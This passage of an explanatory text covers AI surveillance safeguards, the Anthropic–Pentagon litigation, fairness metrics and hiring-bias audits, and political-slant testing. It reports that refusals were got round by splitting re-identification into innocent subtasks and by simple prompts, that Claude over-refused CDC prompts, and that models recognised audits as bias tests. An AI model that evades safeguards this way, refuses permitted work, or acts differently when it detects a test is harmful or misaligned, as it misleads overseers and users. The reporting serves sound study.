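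Post-training can teach the model to refuse. This works best against crude requests, such as a man asking for the new address of a woman who has left him. Refusals seem to have been weak in practice, since Lermen and colleagues simply asked leading models to uncover the person behind a profile and usually got an answer. Strict refusals can also get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix this.

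Even a model that reliably refused to re-identify people would have trouble recognising the separate steps of the job. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier work by a researcher named Li, who got round safeguards by dividing re-identification into tasks that each looked innocent. Li tried this on 24 of the scientists' interviews and recovered six identities. Students and market researchers routinely ask for summaries of what somebody writes about, and recruiters compare biographies. A harmful request can be worded identically, and the model has only the wording to go on. Refusing all such requests would make it useless for a lot of legitimate work. A determined customer can also spread the tasks over several accounts or companies, so that no single developer sees the whole plan.

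Surveillance is easier to detect across many requests than within one. A recruiter may look up 20 candidates a day, but few people have a good reason to profile 20,000 strangers. Developers can therefore limit bulk use. With a cap of 100 profiles a day, one account would need more than 27 years to get through a million people. A thousand accounts would need only ten days, so the cap does little unless the developer also reviews accounts and notices when many of them belong to the same customer. That review requires looking at what customers do, which raises the same privacy problems as giving developers access to chats.

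Before selling large-scale access, a developer can ask the buyer who it is, whose data it will process and under what legal authority. It can ask more of a police force or a data broker than of a business with little reason to monitor people. These checks are weaker when access is resold, because the developer may know only the company that built the application, and not the customers who use it to watch people.

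Contract terms can fill part of that gap. They can require the application builder to pass the limits on, delete data after a fixed period and keep logs that an auditor can inspect. They can also let the developer end the contract after a breach, but someone has to detect the breach first, and the developer cannot monitor how some customers use the system.

All of these measures depend on the developer running the model or at least knowing who has it. If the developer publishes the model for download, anyone can run it on private hardware, where the developer can't review accounts or cap use, and can often retrain it not to refuse. For models that stay on the developer's servers, refusals are more useful against a lone stalker, but bulk limits combined with customer checks are probably the best protection against mass surveillance, because they restrict the large-scale monitoring that AI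 has made easier.

### The European Union's bans

A law can bind the customer as well as the developer. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited several kinds of surveillance since February 2025. For example, nobody may sell or use an AI system that builds or expands a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras. Untargeted scraping collects whatever faces turn up rather than looking for a particular person.

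The Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from such data, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits, though they may use it to support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

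The rule on live facial recognition in public places has more exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, and national law must allow it. Searching recorded footage afterwards is not banned but has its own conditions.

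These bans fit the older technology better than the newer one because they concentrate on faces and other biometric data, whereas the agent in the Hacker News experiment worked from text. The AI Act bans companies from inferring people's political opinions from their voices, but this ban does not cover inferring the same opinions from forum posts, so victims of that practice have to rely on data protection law.

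The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Intelligence agencies hold some of the largest collections of personal data, and when they buy a model, the developer's contract may be the only AI-specific limit on its use. A dispute in the United States has tested how effective such a limit is.

### Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave them a looser usage policy than it gave other customers. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Only the contract enforced these two limits. Anthropic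 could not see what the Defense Department typed and had no technical means to alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. When people had to read such records, the labour involved limited what an agency could learn from them. Amodei also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

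On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

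Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That same day, the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

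### Judge Lin's ruling and what it left open

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, since the important facts were not in dispute.

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She was not persuaded by the government's argument that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and in his four-page memorandum justifying the label, Michael complained of Anthropic's hostility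 "through the press".

She also held that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting, and that the label did not fit the law it was based on. That law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, and a supplier that openly insists on a contract term is doing neither.

The ruling does not entitle Anthropic to a contract. The final order leaves the department free to move to another provider (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). According to Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Lin also did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Anthropic won largely because it had criticised the government in public and the government had responded with insults and a boycott. A developer that declined the same clause and ended up on the same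 list without a public dispute might have a weaker case.

### The second court

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under a 2018 procurement security law. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. On 25 September it ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

The outcome depended heavily on the statute's wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but thought them irrelevant. Anthropic's strongest factual point was that it cannot alter a model once the department has installed it. The judges answered that the department will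 need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves. On free speech, the majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and read it as meaning deliberate and deceptive acts. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

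Henderson's argument seems stronger than the majority's. Any company that retrains its model could make it refuse something in future, so on the majority's reading almost any AI supplier that turns down a contract clause could qualify as a security risk. The government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. But the majority's concern has some basis, because a department that plans operations around a model depends on what the next version will refuse, and outsiders cannot predict a model's future behaviour from its code.

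The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, while Lin's order prevents the wider boycott and the ban at other agencies. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) confirmed that her ruling remained in effect after the September decision.

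Both cases could go on for years. The government appealed against Lin's provisional order in April, and the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

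### What other developers accepted

In January 2026, Hegseth had ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

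OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and that the department already reflected this principle in law and policy. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater". If the prohibition covers only surveillance that is already illegal, it adds little to a clause allowing all lawful uses. If it covers more, the department gave OpenAI something very similar to what it had refused Anthropic. Settling the question would require knowing how the contract defines surveillance, whether it refers to the law at the time of signing or to the law as it changes, and who decides when the two sides disagree.

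Anthropic's own terms were narrower than the publicity suggested. They protected only Americans from mass surveillance and allowed intelligence work on foreigners. Anthropic also could not see how the department used Claude, so it could not have detected a breach. Asking questions was also risky. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, and Michael's memorandum cited this as one reason for distrusting the company.

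### Company or government

Hegseth and Trump argued that voters choose a government to make decisions about national security and that nobody elected the executives of an AI company. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument is serious even for people who dislike this government. A company that can forbid mass surveillance can later forbid something most citizens want, and they cannot vote it out. If several suppliers each set their own limits, a soldier or an investigator may have to work out during an emergency whose terms apply. A government also knows things about threats that it can't share with a supplier.

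One argument for letting companies refuse is that elections are a weak check on domestic surveillance. The people in charge of it can use it against journalists, opponents and anyone else who might help to remove them, and much of it happens in secret, so voters never get to judge it. "Lawful" is a low standard when the law dates from a time when reading everybody's records was too expensive. The developer also knows how its product fails, and no one expects an engineering firm to certify a bridge for loads it considers unsafe. Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which filed briefs supporting Anthropic, argues that the state should not penalise companies for refusing to take part in mass surveillance.

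Much of the conflict disappears if we distinguish refusing to supply a service from deciding what the government may do. When Anthropic turned down the clause, the department could still buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. That is much less than the "veto power" Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. The refusal would have been closer to a veto if Anthropic had been the only possible supplier, or if it could have secretly switched off a model in the middle of an operation, but neither was true. So the government had good grounds for choosing another supplier, but poor grounds for punishing Anthropic for refusing.

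A company's refusal achieves little alone. The Department of War found another supplier within a few hours, and a company under financial pressure can drop its own restrictions at any time. Only a legislature can set a limit that applies to every supplier and every agency. Congress has so far taken up the narrower issue of protecting companies that refuse. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions a defence bill that would forbid the government to label a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would not restrict what agencies may do with models from companies that accept their terms.

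## Measuring and reducing bias against groups

Employers, banks and hospitals use AI to judge people as well as to monitor them. Suppose a logistics company uses a language model to decide which job applicants get a phone interview. If the model favours one group, the same bias can recur at every company that uses it, and rejected applicants will rarely learn of it. This bias can arise without anyone intending it, so developers have to measure it to know whether it exists.

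### Where bias enters

Some bias comes from the training data. Text from the internet associates certain jobs with men and others with women, and a model picks up these associations. The labels, the answers a system learns to predict, can add more bias. If a company trains a hiring tool on its past employees and labels those who were promoted as good hires, the tool learns whom managers liked to promote. Training it on more records of the same kind would only make it match the managers' preferences more closely.

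Post-training can weaken a bias or reverse it, for instance if the people who rate a model's answers object to discrimination against one group but overlook it against another. The prompt can also affect bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) told five models to estimate applicants' salaries in the role of either a regular recruiter or a senior human resources expert. Changing the role widened the gap between the estimates for men and women in some models and narrowed it in others.

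The company's rule for turning the model's output into a decision can add bias. Requiring a minimum number of years of unbroken employment, for example, screens out many women who took time off to raise children. The order in which candidates are listed can also matter. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) had models rank four candidates at a time and found that the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places in the ranking. A company that always lists applicants alphabetically would give this advantage to the same surnames every time, which it could easily avoid by shuffling the list.

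### Decisions, accuracy and portrayal

Bias can affect who gets the interview, how often the system is right about people, and how it describes them. A system can be biased in one of these ways but not in another. Suppose the tool invites 30% of men and 30% of women, but picks the best men and a random selection of women. The invitation rates are equal, yet the tool is far less accurate for women, and the best of them often miss out. The weaker Spanish answers about voting were also a problem of accuracy, since the chatbots made no decisions about anyone.

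A system can harm a group by portraying it in a demeaning way, for instance by making the criminal in every story an immigrant. The harm can also be subtler. When Keita and colleagues asked models for short recommendations, the models used more words about warmth for women than for men, and fewer about agency, such as "decisive". The models were largely repeating words from the résumés, where the researchers had put words like "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. The difference shrank sharply when the researchers left those words out of the count.

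In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million résumé summaries from four models, changing only the candidates' names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently hurting one group. An audit that reports only the average gap between groups could miss the problem, because gains for some candidates can cancel out losses for others.

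### Three measures of a fair decision

Suppose the logistics company's tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 500 are qualified for the job, compared with 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified but rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 400 | 760 |

Equal selection rates would require the tool to select the same share of each group, but it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Equal predictive value means that selected people are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. The tool meets this standard, because 80% of the people it selects in each group are qualified. Equal error rates would require it to make each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. It rejects 20% of the qualified applicants in each group, but selects 20% of the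 unqualified applicants in group A and only 5% in group B.

Tuning the tool does not normally remove this conflict, because the following equation holds for any group:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] · [(1−PPV)/PPV] · (1−FNR)

The base rate (p) is the share of the group that is qualified. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom it rejects. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who are qualified.

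The equation follows from counting. In a group of N people, p·N are qualified, and the tool selects a share of 1−FNR of them. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects an average of (1−PPV)/PPV unqualified people, or one for every four qualified people when PPV is 0.8. Multiplying these three quantities gives the number of unqualified people selected. Dividing that by the (1−p)·N unqualified people in the group cancels N and gives the false-positive rate.

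With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the product of the last two factors is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both groups. In group A the base rate is 0.5, so the first factor is 1 and the false-positive rate is 20%. In group B the base rate is 0.2, so the first factor is 0.25 and the false-positive rate is 5%. When base rates differ, a tool that selects any unqualified people cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across groups, unless it selects nobody who is qualified.

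### What each measure commits a developer to

A developer that chooses equal predictive value ensures that invited applicants are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. It also accepts that an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. That may seem tolerable in hiring, where a false positive benefits the applicant. But if a fraud detector had the same error rates, a false positive would be a false accusation, and innocent people in group A would be accused four times as often as those in group B.

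Equal error rates would protect those innocent people. In the hiring example, the tool could equalise its error rates by selecting 160 unqualified people from group B instead of 40. But then only half of the people it selected from group B would be qualified, and interviewers might start to distrust everyone from that group.

Requiring equal selection rates reduces accuracy the most here. To select 500 people from group B, the company would have to take at least 300 who are unqualified. If it cut group A to 200, it would turn away at least 300 who are qualified. But the measure has the important advantage of not depending on the label "qualified". If group B's low base rate reflects managers' prejudiced refusal to promote its members, error rates and predictive value are both calculated from labels distorted by that prejudice.

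The choice of fairness measure should therefore depend on how mistakes affect people and how reliable the labels are. Equal error rates make most sense when the main danger is a false accusation and someone can later establish the truth. For hiring tools trained on managers' past opinions, unequal selection rates are a better warning sign, though they do not prove bias, because the groups may differ in experience.

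### How a paired test works

A paired test avoids the problem of base rates by comparing two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership. Economists have long sent such applications to employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the method to language models:

1. They drew about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs.
2. For each advertisement they created four pairs of fictitious candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.
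3. They showed each model one candidate at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They used the same instructions throughout and a setting that minimises random variation in the answers.
4. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, since only those pairs reveal a preference.

GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It chose the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs in favour of White names. A model with no preference would have chosen each about 698 times, and seldom have been off by more than 40, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

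A paired test can miss bias caused by penalising a trait both candidates share. If the model penalises career breaks, it marks down both candidates in a pair equally, so the test shows no difference even though the penalty hurts mothers more than other applicants. A developer needs selection rates from real use to detect this.

### Three audits with three different results

Gao and colleagues ran their test on 14 models, and only GPT-3.5 favoured White names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. For comparison, in a field experiment cited by Keita and colleagues, with more than 83,000 applications to human employers, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 points. The reversal is well documented for these models, but GPT-3.5 is the only evidence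 that an older generation favoured White names.

Keita and colleagues found a gender gap in the opposite direction. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. All five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, gave the male versions higher salary estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. For a woman whose salary is estimated at $50,000, the difference is $490 to $1,410 a year. Differences by race were less consistent.

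The male and female résumés differed in more than their names, however. In a separate test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptive words and the identity details (name, title and pronouns) independently. The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, but the male identity details clearly did so in only four. In those four, the identity details accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. So some of the models responded both to gender itself and to a writing style that the researchers had assigned to men.

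Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable bias. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The profiles differed only in the name. They planned 36 comparisons between White people and other groups. One or two would probably look significant by luck alone, so the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and none remained significant. For yes-or-no decisions on job applicants, the data rule out a gap between Black and White names of more than about half a point, averaged over the five models.

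An audit can easily mislead. When the models saw one profile under four names, they ranked all four equally every time, and when asked about the purpose of the request, they described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. The researchers therefore also mixed stronger and weaker profiles to make the comparison less obvious. One side test still seemed to show a gap of 0.32 until they noticed that the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. On applications where both groups of names appeared, the gap was 0.01.

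The study's null result does not rule out a small penalty in the rankings of loan applicants and patients, and the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field. It also signalled groups only by name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so a model whose answers don't change with the name Lakisha may still answer differently when the signal is a dialect or a women's college.

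The three audits used different models, questions and signals, so their results do not contradict each other. They suggest that recent models have little or no bias against Black-sounding names in simple hiring decisions, and that some favour them. They are weak evidence about salary advice or about a product with its own prompt and cutoff. An applicant who loses an interview because of a White-sounding name is also treated unfairly, so reversing the gap is not a success.

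### Changing the model or its instructions

Developers can change the training data so that group membership no longer predicts the outcome, for example by adding a copy of each application with the names swapped. Swapping names does not remove other clues to group membership, such as a postcode or a hobby. Developers can also collect better labels, such as scores on a work test instead of promotions, or more examples from groups the model serves badly. Greater accuracy can widen gaps between groups, as in research on American lending, cited by Gao and colleagues, in which machine learning predicted better overall but increased racial disparities. The hiring audits compare finished models, so they cannot show how much any one change to the data reduced bias.

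Post-training may explain the reversal that Gao and colleagues found. OpenAI's models first favoured White names by 2.12 points, then favoured Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. The researchers suggest that developers first overcorrected and then improved their methods. This explanation fits the results, but nobody tested it, and OpenAI changed much else between these models. Any developer that trains against one bias should therefore test for the opposite one afterwards.

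An instruction not to discriminate is easy to add to a prompt, but it is unreliable. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the researchers added realistic context about the employer. Interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Other work they cite found that fairness instructions reduced bias against disabled applicants in one case but only hid racial bias in another.

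### Removing cues, moving cutoffs and adding people

A company can delete names, titles and pronouns before the model reads an application. Where Keita and colleagues could detect an effect of those details, deleting them would remove about a third to three fifths of the salary gap. The pain management study also cites work on nine models in which the ordinary prose of résumés still revealed applicants' identity after the personal details were taken out. Stricter editing would remove more clues, but also relevant experience, such as leading a society of Black engineers.

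Deleting identity details also prevents a company from comparing results between groups, because it no longer knows who belongs to which group. It can solve this by storing the details separately, where auditors can use them but the screening model cannot.

Adjusting the cutoff doesn't require retraining the model, and its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the logistics company lowers the required score for group B and selects 120 more people from that group, of whom 20 are qualified. It now misses 10% of group B's qualified applicants instead of 20%, but only 56% of those it selects from the group are qualified, down from 80%. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cutoffs by race or sex on employment-related tests, which may well include a model's scores. A safer approach is to lower the cutoff for everyone and use a work test to choose among the larger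 group.

Human review helps only if the reviewer is able to disagree with the model and sometimes does. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary also depends on the model's wording. The company can ask reviewers to read the application and record a judgment before they see the score, though this takes more time and reduces the savings. Reviewers have biases too, as the field experiment with human employers showed. The best check is to send paired applications through the whole process, including human review, and compare the final decisions.

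### Duties in the European Union and Colorado

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Its requirements for such systems take effect in stages and include data governance. According to Kuenzler and Schmid, developers must use representative training data and look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also keep identifying and reducing such risks, including those in the system's output. The law does not specify which fairness measure to use, so developers still have to choose one and should explain their choice.

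Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but never put it into practice. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026, and the legislature replaced it the next month. In *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, Scace (2026) explains that the old law required companies using AI to take steps to prevent discrimination, while the new one mainly requires them to inform people.

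Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and public services. A developer must tell its customers the system's purpose, the kinds of data it was trained on, and its known limitations. A deployer must tell people that it uses the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. That person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, and must look at the original evidence and not simply accept the system's output.

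New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Colorado's new law does not require anyone to test for bias and relies more on liability after the harm. Courts hearing claims under the state's existing discrimination laws must divide fault between developer and deployer according to their share in the violation, and neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also exempts general chatbots that nobody markets for the decisions it covers, provided that their usage policy prohibits that use. So the company that turns a general model into a hiring tool will usually carry more of the burden than the model's developer.

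Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the state has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" without binding itself to do so. Concentrating on intentional violations is a poor way to reduce bias, since most biased systems discriminate without anyone planning it.

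### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important American test of whether a software supplier is liable for discrimination. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them by race, sex, age and disability at the many employers that use it. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let the claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

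The plaintiffs now want to represent much larger groups. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's reply of 10 November. Workday argues that it only supplies software, that each employer turns on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that the software ever scored most of the 15,000. According to Workday, the plaintiffs who gave statements got the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

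Workday's point about configuration is serious, because a cutoff chosen by one employer could cause a bias that the software does not have elsewhere. The comparison of employers is weaker because most applications fail everywhere, so rejections from both kinds of employer reveal little about whether the rates differ. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others handed over do not contain it. Running paired applications through each feature would be more informative, though it would test only the current version. Applicants also have trouble proving that the software scored them at all. Colorado's notices should make this easier for people rejected from January onwards.

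Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027 and then decide whether the applicants can sue as a group. This matters because few people can afford to sue over one rejected application. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

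## Testing and correcting political slant

The paired tests that reveal bias in hiring tools can also measure political slant, but the results are harder to score. Political camps use different arguments and evidence, so a tester must first decide what equal treatment means.

### Where slant comes from

A model first picks up opinions from its training text, which overrepresents people who write a lot online. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes an early test that compared models' opinions with public polling. Shibani Santurkar, who led the research, said some models often express the dominant view of certain groups and underrepresent others.

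Post-training can strengthen a model's political lean. Companies commonly pay people to rate answers and then train the model towards the answers the raters prefer, so the raters' politics can influence it. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, cite a study of 18 models that preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and did so more strongly after post-training. The raters may be the reason, but post-training changes many things at once. Another study they cite found that training models to be truthful was enough to move them to the left.

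Developers also write rules for political topics. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should not offer political opinions unasked, should prefer neutral terms, and should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would accept. Anthropic also rewards Claude in training for traits such as respecting both traditional and progressive values. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes this as bringing Claude into line with current political demands in the United States. However, Kuenzler and Schmid warn that training a model to avoid certain content can introduce new bias.

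Whoever writes the system prompt can change a model's politics without retraining it. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt to include the company's political rules. Companies that build products on Claude don't have to adopt those rules, so the same model can be even-handed in Anthropic's app and partisan on an advocacy group's website.

### How slant shows in an answer

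Political slant is most obvious when a model refuses a request about one group but fulfils the same request about another. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it gave ten numbered criticisms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. The first answer attributed harms to Christianity itself, while the second attributed them to governments, extremists or patriarchal interpretations.

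A model can also slant an answer by using one side's vocabulary, such as "illegal" or "undocumented" immigrants, or by attaching caveats to only one side's claims. Readers rarely notice this because each choice is defensible on its own and they see only one answer.

Emphasis and omission are even harder to spot. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A professional debater had written 243 arguments on these topics, split almost evenly between the two sides. Another model checked which arguments each answer included, how much space it gave them and whether it dismissed them.

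All eight models gave more space to left-wing economic arguments than to right-wing ones. They also favoured libertarian arguments, which oppose state control of personal conduct, over "authoritarian" ones, which support it. On social questions, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. Of the answers that opened with an authoritarian argument, 9.6% raised it only to dismiss it, compared with 2.0% of those that opened with a libertarian one. No model covered more than 58.4% of the arguments, even when allowed 1,000 words, so omissions indicate slant only when they are one-sided. The economic result is less certain because it rests on nine topics. The researchers did not judge whether the favoured arguments were better.

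### Why forced choices can mislead

The traditional test is a political questionnaire. The Political Compass, for example, uses a model's responses to a series of statements to place it on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. Such tests are simple to run and make models easy to compare, but few users talk to a chatbot this way. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used real posts by politicians instead and found that a model's stance could change with the prompt, even when the underlying question was the same.

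A score in the centre can also be meaningless. A model that answers at random will agree with about as many left-wing statements as right-wing ones, so it will look moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that random answering may explain many of the centrist scores of very small models.

A test before the 2026 midterms shows how much depends on the set-up. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 races, without hedging. It asked three times per race, with web search on. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts:

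| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Named a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, favoured party | 1,082 Democrats (97%) | 952 Republicans (92%) |

The 92% figure in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) excludes Grok's refusals. With refusals included, Grok chose a Republican 66% of the time and GPT chose a Democrat 75% of the time, which is still a large difference given that both models received identical questions.

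When the researchers turned off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. This test changed two things at once, but in a smaller test reported in Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to depend heavily on what it searches for and finds. Begeek also reports that the researchers noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some requests to Grok.

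The consumer versions of both chatbots refused to answer the question. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the test therefore did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that simple prompts bypassed the refusals and mostly produced the same recommendations. He also expects the hidden preference to affect milder questions, such as which issues matter most. That is plausible, but a forced-choice test cannot show how often it happens.

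### A paired request, scored

Asking for the same work on behalf of each side is more realistic. Suppose a tester asks a model for a persuasive essay in favour of requiring photo identification at polling stations, and in a separate conversation for one against. The invented results are:

| | Essay in favour | Essay against |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 310 words | 620 words |
| Separate arguments | 2 | 5 |
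| Concessions to the other side | 4 | 1 |
| False factual claims | 0 of 4 | 1 of 9 |

The model put less effort into the essay in favour, which is half as long and has fewer arguments. It also hedged that essay far more, with a concession every 78 words compared with one every 620 words in the essay against. Both differences disadvantage supporters of the requirement. But the essay against is less accurate, and a score based only on effort would reward the model for the false claim in it. The developer should strengthen the essay in favour and correct the false claim in the essay against.

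A tester needs many such pairs and must also detect models that treat both requests equally by refusing them or by filling both essays with caveats. Phan and colleagues therefore score the balance between the two answers separately from how helpful each one is.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

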